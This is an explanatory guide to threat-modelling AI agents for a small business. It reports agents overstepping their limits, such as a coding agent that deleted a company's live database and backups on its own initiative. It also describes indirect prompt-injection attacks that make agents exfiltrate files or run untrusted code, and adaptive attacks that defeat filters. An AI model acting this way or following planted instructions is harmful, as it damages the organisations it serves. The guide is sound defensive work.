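Meta says its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. A threat model that lists only attackers also leaves them out, though agents do cause serious damage without being attacked.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They sorted the records with an AI model, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases in which agents harmed organisations, and in 188 of these they found no outside attacker.

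The count is a weak guide to how common such accidents are. Public reports favour dramatic failures, and Cyera sells products that protect company data from agents. The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. It elsewhere describes the 188 as cases that affected live business systems, and its three categories of incident add up to 218. It counts three runaway bills of exactly $47,000 each as separate incidents, but they may be versions of one story.

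Mascellino (2026) reports an EMA survey in which 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents act out of scope. This suggests the problem is widespread among larger companies, but the percentage doesn't measure how often agents overstepped or how much harm they did.

The individual cases are more useful than the totals. In April 2026, a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. It ran into a credential problem and, on its own initiative, made a call that deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup. Nobody had deceived the agent. A credential that couldn't delete live data would have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup that the agent couldn't access would have made recovery much easier.

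For the shop, this means asking what would happen if the agent took each path by mistake. The original order key, which could change orders and prices, then looks riskier, because the agent might change a price without any attacker's involvement to "correct" an order that doesn't match a complaint. Most of the shop's boundaries work the same way in either case. The refund limit, for example, applies whether the agent is confused or following a stranger's instructions.

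A few accidents need their own controls. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, needs a spending limit. Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying a task with nothing to stop it. A loss like that would be painful for a twelve-person shop, and setting a limit with the model supplier takes only a few minutes.

### Checking the model against the OWASP list

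The manager can use a list compiled by others to find threats they forgot. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 contributors worked on the list, including researchers, users of agents and security suppliers, and a board with members from bodies such as NIST reviewed it. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes one of the list's principles, "least agency", as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

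Applied to the shop, the ten risks look like this.

| OWASP risk | How it could appear in the shop | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | A ticket turns the agent from answering a complaint to collecting customer data | Lookups return only the sender's orders |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent splits a large refund into small ones | The cap covers all refunds on an order |
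| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses the owner's key and can change prices | A separate, read-only key |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A connector update adds a tool that exports tickets | New tools stay off until someone reviews them |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | A flaw in the attachment reader runs code from a file | The reader runs in a sandbox; the agent has no shell |
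| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false note says that a customer is always owed refunds | No memory, and a fresh context for each ticket |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | None while the shop has one agent | A new review before adding another |
| 8. Cascading failures | The courier wrongly marks every parcel lost, and the agent refunds them | Ten refunds a day |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | Staff approve a £200 refund because the agent's summary is convincing | The approver sees the ticket and order, not just the summary |
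| 10. Rogue agents | The agent drifts into refunding every unhappy customer | The refund limits, the daily check and an off switch |

The check adds one thing the manager had missed, the program that opens attachments. It also shows that a small design can avoid whole categories of threat. The shop has only one agent, so it doesn't need to consider communication between agents.

The risk names can mislead. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as compromised or malicious ones that collude or copy themselves, which sounds remote from a support desk. But Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* points out that OWASP's entry also covers an agent whose behaviour drifts without an attacker in control. It also complains that such failures remain "edge cases" in a list built around adversaries. Cyera has a product to sell too, but the table supports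 its point. Most of the risks read naturally as attacks, so the shop has to ask separately about accidents.

Filling in all ten rows doesn't prove that the shop is safe. Schneider makes this point about an OWASP document from May 2026 that matches the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. A match means that a requirement is relevant to a risk, but the control may still be too weak for a particular system. The shop could use the document to question a supplier that advertises the certificate, but doesn't need it for its own two- or three-page threat model.

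### Choosing a framework

The government agencies and OpenAI recommend several established methods, which answer different questions.

| Framework | What it helps to find | Use to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, from Microsoft | Six kinds of threat to each part of a system | Quick questions to ask about the agent |
| MITRE ATLAS | Known techniques for attacking AI systems | Ideas for whoever tests the agent |
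| MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Gaps in seven layers, from the model to the surrounding agents | Mostly a checklist for suppliers |
| STPA, developed at MIT | Unsafe actions that can arise even when every part works | Accidents and bad timing |

STRIDE stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action when no record can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts usually draw the system and check each part for all six threats. Schneider argues that this misses the attacks that matter most for agents, which pass through several parts without breaking any of them. His example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that attackers could exploit without a click from the victim. The attack moved from outside text to what the assistant retrieved, then to its plan, and then to tools that sent data out. A reviewer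 checking each part separately could have approved them all, since each did what its designers intended.

OpenAI still recommends STRIDE, among other methods. It thinks the biggest change is in how people use traditional frameworks. It also suggests treating the agent as an actor in the organisation as well as a service.

The shop offers a small test of this disagreement. The manager could check each part separately and find nothing wrong. The ticket form accepts messages from anyone, as it should, the lookup has a valid key, the mail service accepts the shop's credential and the payment service permits refunds. To see that a ticket could expose another customer's address, the manager has to consider how these parts combine.

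Now suppose the manager treats the agent as a new temporary worker who tends to believe what they read. Spoofing would mean a customer posing as someone else in a ticket. Information disclosure would mean the agent telling one customer about another, and elevation of privilege would mean a customer using the agent's power to issue refunds. The shop also has a repudiation problem, because its payment log records a refund without the ticket that led to it. Denial of service would mean an attacker using up the day's refunds.

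This finds the main dangers, so STRIDE's categories are adequate. But it finds the delivery note only if the manager has already listed the note as an input and followed it from checkout to the agent. Schneider accepts that STRIDE works when analysts apply it to the whole attack path, so the shop should trace the paths first, then ask the six questions about the agent on each one. Neither Schneider nor OpenAI reports a trial comparing the methods on the same system, so the preference for tracing paths first rests on reasoning and examples like this one.

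MITRE ATLAS is less useful at this stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for threat modelling but warn that it focuses on language model weaknesses and may miss attacks specific to agents. MAESTRO's seven layers include foundation models, data operations and deployment infrastructure. A shop that rents its agent controls little of this, although it might use the layers to decide what to ask its supplier.

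System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can add the most to the shop's model. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, even if no part is broken. The analyst takes each important action and asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, perform it, perform it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The government agencies recommend STPA and its security version because agents' risks often come from interactions between parts.

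A full analysis would be too much for the shop, but asking the questions about refunds takes only a few minutes. The agent might fail to refund a customer who is owed money, or refund one who isn't. It might keep refunding lost parcels after the courier has found them. It might refund an order that an employee refunded by phone an hour earlier. In that last case, the agent and the employee would both have followed the policy, and no attacker would be involved. To prevent it, the refund program has to count refunds made by staff as well as its own.

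### Owners and new reviews

Each path needs a named person who keeps its boundary working. In the shop, the support manager is responsible for most paths. The bookkeeper checks refunds each morning and is responsible for the refund limits, so the support manager, who wants tickets answered faster, can't raise them alone. The entry for one path might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path | Ticket or delivery note → agent → refund |
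| Worst result | £400 between daily checks |
| Boundary | £40 per order and ten refunds in any 24 hours, enforced outside the model |
| If it fails | Stop the agent, cancel its payment key, review refunds since the last check |
| Evidence | Bookkeeper tried a £41 refund and an eleventh refund; the program refused both |
| Owner | Bookkeeper; the support manager covers holidays |
| Review again if | Anyone changes the cap, the payment service, the refund program or who checks refunds |

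OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. It also warns that an update can give a read-only connector write access, so the shop needs to watch for changes it didn't make. The manager also requires a review after a new model version, any change to who can edit the refund policy, and any incident or near miss.

Changes in the business can affect the threat model even when the software stays the same. If the shop starts selling £300 pans, more refunds will go to staff, who may ask for a higher cap. If the bookkeeper moves to a three-day week, the longest gap between checks may grow from one day to four or more, and the maximum loss from £400 to at least £1,600. The shop should therefore also review the threat model at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months.

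## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An attacker can try to misuse the kitchenware shop's agent without a password, by sending a ticket that contains instructions and hoping the agent follows them. In its threat model, the shop assumes this will sometimes work. How often depends on the agent's model, the defences around it, the wording of the agent's task and how many times the attacker can try.

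### From a writable surface to a tool call

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves text somewhere outsiders can write, such as a mailbox, a ticket form, a web page or a shared file, and waits for the agent to read it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of defences against injection, assumes an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor which defence the agent has, and who writes a single text meant to work across many requests.

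When someone at the shop makes a routine request, such as telling the agent to answer the morning's tickets, the planted text enters the context next to the shop's own instructions. If the model follows the planted text, it may call a tool nobody asked for, such as one that exports customer records. It may also call the right tool with the attacker's values, so that a refund the shop does owe goes out for the wrong amount. The second kind of call is harder to spot in a log, because the log shows the tool that staff expected. The harness runs both kinds as usual.

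Staff may not notice an attack, since an agent can do both the user's task and the attacker's in the same session. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, tested a small open model on 1,187 tasks with hostile text in the tool results. The model completed 61% of the tasks, but only 40% without also doing what the attacker wanted. In about a fifth of the tasks, then, the user got the right result and the attack also succeeded. A shop that checks only whether customers get their answers would miss these attacks.

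Two tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), show how planted text can make an agent misuse its access. In one, CAISI staff gave an agent command-line access to a simulated computer and hid instructions in material for an ordinary task. The agent often followed them and downloaded and ran a program from an untrusted web address, which would let an attacker run any code on that machine. In the other, hidden instructions often got the agent to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. An agent without a command line couldn't have run the program, and a fixed list of allowed recipients would have prevented the agent from sending the files to a stranger.

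EchoLeak, the Microsoft Copilot vulnerability mentioned earlier, used a similar route. Closing the outgoing channel blocks that route even if the assistant still follows the hidden instructions.

### How planted text outlasts the session

Memory can carry an injection into later sessions, as with the invoice firm's false note about a supplier's bank details. If the shop turned its agent's memory back on, an injection in one customer's ticket could also affect how the agent treats other customers. For example, the ticket might cause the agent to save a false note that the shop replaces a certain range of plates without proof of damage. The agent might then offer a replacement to anyone who writes about those plates.

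Such a note is hard to spot because the agent wrote it in its own words, without odd phrasing that might make a person suspicious.

Narisetty and colleagues therefore class stored memory as untrusted, along with web pages and email. A harness can apply this by saving the source of each note and trusting the note no more than its source. The agent could then use a note from a ticket to recall that a customer prefers email, but not to justify a refund. Keeping a separate memory for each customer confines a false note to the customer whose ticket produced it, and an expiry date limits how long it lasts. If a supplier offers none of these features, a small organisation is usually better off leaving memory disabled.

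That doesn't remove every form of persistence, though. If the agent writes a summary on each ticket and later reads a customer's old tickets, the helpdesk is acting as its memory. A shared document that the agent edits and consults does the same. The threat model should list every place the agent can write to and later read as an input.

### Defences that work on the text or the model

The easiest defence is to mark outside text. The harness adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text in the context, and tells the model which to follow. Sandwiching, a related method, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Neither helps much if the planted text looks like a necessary step in the user's task, because the model can then follow it while trying to do what the user asked.

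Developers can also train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a document. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of this approach on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Existing attacks that had not yet been adapted to the defence scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success. Another kind of training uses examples of injected text and rewards the model for completing the task without obeying the injected instructions. However, the model may learn to resist those examples but not attacks that look different.

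A filter is a separate model, often a small one, that reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an injection. The harness then blocks or removes whatever the filter flags. A filter is easy to add to an existing agent, but it can mistake ordinary requests for injections, because business correspondence is full of instructions, such as a customer asking the shop to send a replacement to their office. A stricter filter lets fewer attacks through but blocks more messages from honest customers.

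Ma and colleagues found that two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the agent's task completion by a quarter to a half even when there was no attack. If the shop's agent normally handled all 80 of its daily tickets, a loss on that scale would send 20 to 40 of them back to staff. The shop can estimate its own loss by running a filter over a few hundred old tickets and counting how many the filter wrongly blocks.

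Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls, rather than examining the wording of the text. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the outside text probably caused them, so MELON flags them. The method fails when planted text affects the first run but not the second.

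All these defences depend on how a model responds to language, so they can make a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Developers often test a defence with a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defence did. An adaptive attacker observes which attacks fail and changes them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Two of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, but the results for injection defences were similar.

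The team used automated searches and ran a competition with more than 500 participants. They compared the two on a subset of scenarios, where the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models against a much more limited attacker. It could see only whether an injection had worked, and it had six rounds to improve each one, with a commercial language model writing the revisions. The defences that restrict the agent's actions instead of judging text generally held up better, but the agent often completed fewer tasks with them.

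CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no added defence. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, its staff developed new attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public test environment, and then tested them on tasks they had held back. The table compares the results for fixed and adaptive attacks in the three studies.

| What the researchers tested | Study | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
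|---|---|---|---|
| Marking and sandwiching | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a form of training | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, a filter, on GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a filter, on GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a filter, on GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | CAISI | 11% | 81% |

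The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the models, tasks and attackers differ. For example, PIGuard's adaptive rate was 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 71% in tests by Nasr and colleagues. One likely reason for the higher figure is that their attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and so could tell when a change had brought the text closer to passing. The shop doesn't show that score to people who email it, but if its filter is free to download, as some are, including ProtectAI's, an attacker could get the score by running a copy.

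These rates also don't predict what share of hostile emails would succeed against a small business. Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a kitchenware shop probably meets more of those than determined specialists. A filter that rarely blocks honest customers is therefore worth having.

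However, relying on attackers to stay unsophisticated would be unwise. AutoDojo's attacker needed only a rented model and a few rounds of feedback, and attackers can reuse each other's work. CAISI found that attacks its team had written for an office environment also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments.

A later public competition, which CAISI helped to analyse, produced similar results. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model followed a planted instruction at least once. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Resistance varied sharply between models, and the more capable ones weren't always more resistant. The shop should therefore compare models specifically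 on resistance to injection, and not choose a model to read strangers' messages just because it is cheap.

Training may still improve on these results. Nasr and colleagues argue, from earlier work on image recognition, that training gives meaningful protection only when the attacks improve as the model does. Zhang and colleagues tried this by training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, including older versions of each so that the defender would stay resistant to earlier attacks. They then trained the defender on examples of other models completing tasks safely under attack. The success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%.

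Training the two models together reduced the attack rate only to 25.8%, and the examples accounted for the rest of the reduction. In the test that produced the 0.2% figure, the attacker could revise its text during a task, but the researchers didn't retrain the attacker against the finished defender. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the defender would fare against an attacker who studies that particular model at length. The improvement is still large, and it didn't make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

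### Loosely worded tasks are easier to hijack

The wording of the user's request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much each request left to outside content. Some requests specified the action and every detail, such as a request to change an address to a given new one. Others named the action but left details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a particular file. The loosest left the choice of action to outside content, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

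With no defence and only fixed attacks, GPT-4o-mini followed the planted instructions in 87.5% of the loosest tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. With PIGuard protecting the same model from adaptive attacks, the rate was 54.2% for the loosest tasks and 17.3% for the fully specified ones. A filter looks for text that resembles an instruction to the model, but when the agent's job is to carry out a list, a planted item can look like any other entry.

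The shop can give strangers less control over the agent by writing narrow standing instructions. Instructions to find the customer's order, answer questions about delivery and pass everything else to staff leave strangers much less choice over what the agent does than instructions to deal with whatever comes into the inbox. This makes the agent less flexible, but the shop mostly needs it for those few jobs.

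The invoice firm has a harder problem, because paying a bill normally means reading the amount and the payee from a document someone else wrote. The firm can instead take both from its own purchase order and supplier records, and use the invoice only to decide which order to look up. If the payment program accepts details only from those records, a bank account number planted in the invoice can't be used for the payment.

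### Why repeated attempts matter

The earlier calculation for a filter that misses 5% of attacks treated every attempt as independent. Test results show how far real attempts depart from that. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be:

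`10 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38%`

`100 attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%`

The published figures are lower, particularly for a hundred attempts, so the attempts were correlated. Whatever made one attempt fail in a given scenario often made the next one fail too.

An invented example shows how this can happen. If a third of the scenarios resisted every attempt and each attempt had a 7% chance of success in the rest, the average success rate would be about 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 67% for a hundred, which is close to what Anthropic reported. Other mixtures would fit as well. But if the truth is anything like this, some agents are safe from a given method of attack, others will almost certainly fail if the attacker persists, and the shop can't tell from the average which kind it has.

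CAISI found a similar pattern when it made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks. Repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. CAISI also warns against looking only at the average, because the tasks differed in difficulty and harm. Getting the agent to run a malicious script was easy and very damaging. Stealing a large amount of data was harder, but still serious enough to need a defence.

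The shop can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. Anyone can easily send a hundred tickets, so the shop could limit how many the agent will handle from one address in a day. An attacker with many addresses can get round this limit, although a sudden rush of strange tickets may attract someone's attention.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models resist injection much better, but how well they resist it depends on how the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

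Two months later, the rates for computer use were far lower. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a single-attempt rate of 0.43%. It also covers a broader test of injection, in which about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. After 100 attempts, that rate rose to 4.8% or 6.1%, depending on whether the model used extended reasoning.

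Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did better again. According to The Decoder, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios that tested it as a browser agent. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the newer model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

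The browser result is impressive, but the true rate may not be zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of about 2% would produce no successes roughly one time in 13. They weren't a random sample, and future attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. The Decoder also describes the near-immunity as applying to Anthropic's own software, so a business that uses the same model in another company's software may get different results.

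The fall in success rates is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic sells these models and chose which tests to publish. For a small organisation, switching to a more resistant model may be the easiest way to reduce the risk of injection. Before relying on a published rate, the organisation should ask the supplier whether the test used the same kind of agent, how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt, and which safeguards were on.

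A more resistant model makes a false refund less likely, but it doesn't change the shop's maximum loss, so the shop should keep the refund limit no matter how well the model does in tests.

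## Rules enforced outside the model

The shop's refund program compares the refund the agent has requested with the order record and the shop's limits. It never reads the ticket, so its answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the ticket is. Security engineers call a program like this a reference monitor. It runs outside the model and checks every tool call against fixed rules before the call takes effect.

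### What a reference monitor needs

The idea goes back to James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force, which set three requirements. Every request must pass through the monitor, the programs it constrains must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues use these requirements as a checklist for agent defences, and the shop can do the same.

The refund program fails the first requirement if the agent can issue a refund another way. The original payment key might still be in a settings file that the agent can read, or the helpdesk connector might have its own refund function. The program meets the second requirement only if the agent cannot change the £40 cap, the program itself or the order prices it relies on.

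The third requirement favours short programs. *Causality Laundering* (2026), a study of information that leaks through refused tool calls, describes a prototype with about 910 lines of Python enforcement code, which a programmer could read in a day or so. Nobody can read a language model in this way to find out which requests it would approve.

OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A check in the harness covers only the calls the harness makes, but a cap at the payment service would also cover a second agent or an employee's forgotten script.

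### Stopping an action without recognising the attack

The refund cap only compares the requested amount with a fixed limit, so no rewording of the ticket can get a £200 refund past a £40 cap. Unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on detecting whether the ticket is malicious.

Fixed limits don't suit every action, because the same call can be safe at one moment and harmful at another. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that posts to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Posting a meeting summary is fine, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document, so a rule for this case has to account for what the agent has read.

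Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of data integrity offers one such rule, which resembles David C's advice to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it reads. Under this rule, the shop's agent would lose the power to issue refunds as soon as it opened a ticket. That would stop every refund prompted by a hostile ticket, but also every legitimate one, since the agent has to open a ticket to learn that a plate has broken. Researchers have tried several ways to keep this protection while losing less useful work.

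### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text but has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's output under a name, such as `summary_1`, and the planner passes that name to the next tool without receiving the output itself. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps untrusted data from tainting the planner's context.

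Planted text can still mislead the quarantined model and spoil the summary, but it can't affect which tool the planner calls. It may still affect the values passed to that tool. If the planner asks the quarantined model to find the right email address in a document, the planted text can supply the attacker's address, and the planner will pass it on without seeing it.

### CaMeL tracks where each value came from

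CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check on the values. Its planner writes a complete program from the user's request before any outside data arrives. If someone at the invoice firm asks for November's total to go to the bookkeeper, the program might look like this:

```
invoices = find_invoices("November")
total = ask_reader("Add up the amounts", invoices)
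send_email(bookkeeper, total)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the lines in order. Text hidden in an invoice might make the total wrong, but it can't add a fourth line.

The interpreter also tags every function's output with records of where it came from and who may see it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the design, calls these records sources and readers. Here the bookkeeper's address came from the user, so it counts as trusted. The total came partly from suppliers, and only the firm's staff may read it. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks that the address has a trusted source and that the bookkeeper may read the total. If the user had asked the agent to write to the contact named in an invoice, the address would have come from a supplier, and a rule could block the email or refer it to a person.

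This protection requires CaMeL's planner to work without seeing tool outputs. An ordinary agent can work out an output's format by looking at it, but the planner has to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that full output descriptions therefore had to be added to every tool in two benchmarks, though this only has to be done once. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that the planner also has to write in a restricted form of Python, in which it can't use recursion or define its own functions.

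According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injection attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. At those rates, a firm that spends £100 a month on its model would spend about £280 with CaMeL.

The loss of useful work can be much greater for some tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that it completed 37.5% with its rules switched on, about half the share it completed with them off. The paper presents a rival design, which was a reason to look for weaknesses in CaMeL, but it also identifies a specific one. When a CaMeL program fails, the planner tries again using the error message, which may depend on untrusted data. This retry loop runs outside the interpreter that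 enforces the rules. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce the risk, but this does not guarantee protection, so even a carefully built monitor can fall short of the first requirement.

### FIDES labels data, as one support ticket shows

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planner works step by step instead of writing the whole program first. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people on both lists may read it:

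`{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}`

FIDES enforces two basic rules with these labels. A consequential action needs a trusted origin, and information may go only to people on its list of readers. The harness hides data from the planner only if seeing it would lower the planner's own label.

Suppose the shop's agent used FIDES and received a ticket about a broken plate that also contained hidden instructions to fetch another customer's address.

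1. The shop's request to answer the ticket enters the planner's context as trusted.
2. The planner opens the ticket. The mail server has authenticated the sender's address, so the harness labels the address as trusted and shows it to the planner. It labels the message as untrusted and stores it as `ticket_text`, and the planner sees only that name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the ticket concerns a breakage, a late parcel or something else. The harness accepts only one of those three answers. The hidden instructions might cause a wrong answer, but they can't pass through it to the planner.
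4. The planner looks up the sender's order. The people who may read it are the shop's staff and this customer.
5. The quarantined model drafts a reply from the ticket and the order. The draft is untrusted, and its readers are again the staff and this customer.
6. The planner calls the reply tool with the sender's address and the name of the draft. The shop's rule allows untrusted text in the message but requires a trusted recipient who may read it. This reply meets both conditions, so it goes out.

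The hidden instructions never reach a model that could act on them. The labels would also catch honest mistakes. If the planner looked up the wrong customer, only staff would appear on both lists of readers, so the harness would block the reply.

A refund is harder, because the reason for it comes from the ticket. Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule could accept an answer from a short fixed list, since such an answer carries very little information. But the single word "breakage" is enough to release the money, so the shop would still need its cap.

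In the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. Hiding untrusted data reduced that number to 21, and adding rules on actions reduced it to zero. However, the researchers used one fixed type of attack and labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. In practice, an organisation has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

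The rules also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss was intentional, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the names of stored values or read data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, so a current one would probably lose less.

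### Progent checks each call

A firm has to rebuild its agent to use CaMeL, or adopt a new planner to use FIDES. Progent needs much less work, because it puts a check between an existing agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a rule as the name of a tool, a decision to allow or forbid it, and conditions on its arguments. For one ticket, the shop might have these rules:

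- Allow `refund` if the order is 4417 and the amount is at most £40.
- Allow `reply` if the recipient is the ticket's sender.
- Forbid `export_customers`.

Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

Nobody can write rules in advance for everything a general assistant might do. Progent therefore has a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Planted text could deceive that model too, so a solver, a program that reasons by strict logic, compares each revision with the existing rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, revised rules P′ take effect automatically only if:

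`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

A revision to the agent's permissions can remove permissions without approval, but a person or a preset rule must approve any additions. For example, once the agent knows an order's number, a revision could limit refunds to that order without approval, but one that allowed the agent to export customer records would need approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test simulated a careless user who approved every added permission, so the result didn't depend on good human judgement. When people reviewed the first set of rules and every addition, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of revisions needed approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and handwritten rules reduced it to zero.

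*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. This is a serious problem for an assistant with hundreds of tools. But the shop's agent has four tools and one job, so the support manager can write its rules in an afternoon and doesn't need a model to revise them.

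### An independent test of Progent

The results for FIDES and Progent above come from their own designers, who mostly used fixed attacks. Many filters looked strong against fixed attacks until adaptive ones broke them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine, approved step to get the rule-writing model to permit it, and the success rate under this attack was 2.6%.

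The averages include a set of office tasks in which no attack succeeded even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the defence cut the attack success rate from about 39% to 6%, and the adaptive attack succeeded about 4% of the time. The adaptive attack may have done poorly partly because its milder wording, meant to deceive the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. The test covered one weak model and one attack template, with eight user tasks in each of three areas. The researchers who ran it also build security tools on the same principle as Progent.

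Progent also held up in AutoDojo, with different models and a different attacker, which makes the result more convincing. The result also makes sense because clever wording alone can't get past a fixed rule. The attacker has to do harm with a call the rule allows or find a way round the check.

In the independent test, protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues saw little loss with GPT-4o, so the weak model's poor rule-writing may explain much of the difference. Rules that a person writes in advance need no extra model calls.

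### What the rules miss

A rule that relies on labels can fail when the labels are wrong. For example, if an employee pastes a customer's email into a request, the harness may treat the customer's words as the employee's. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. The shop should treat every field as untrusted until someone has checked who can write to it.

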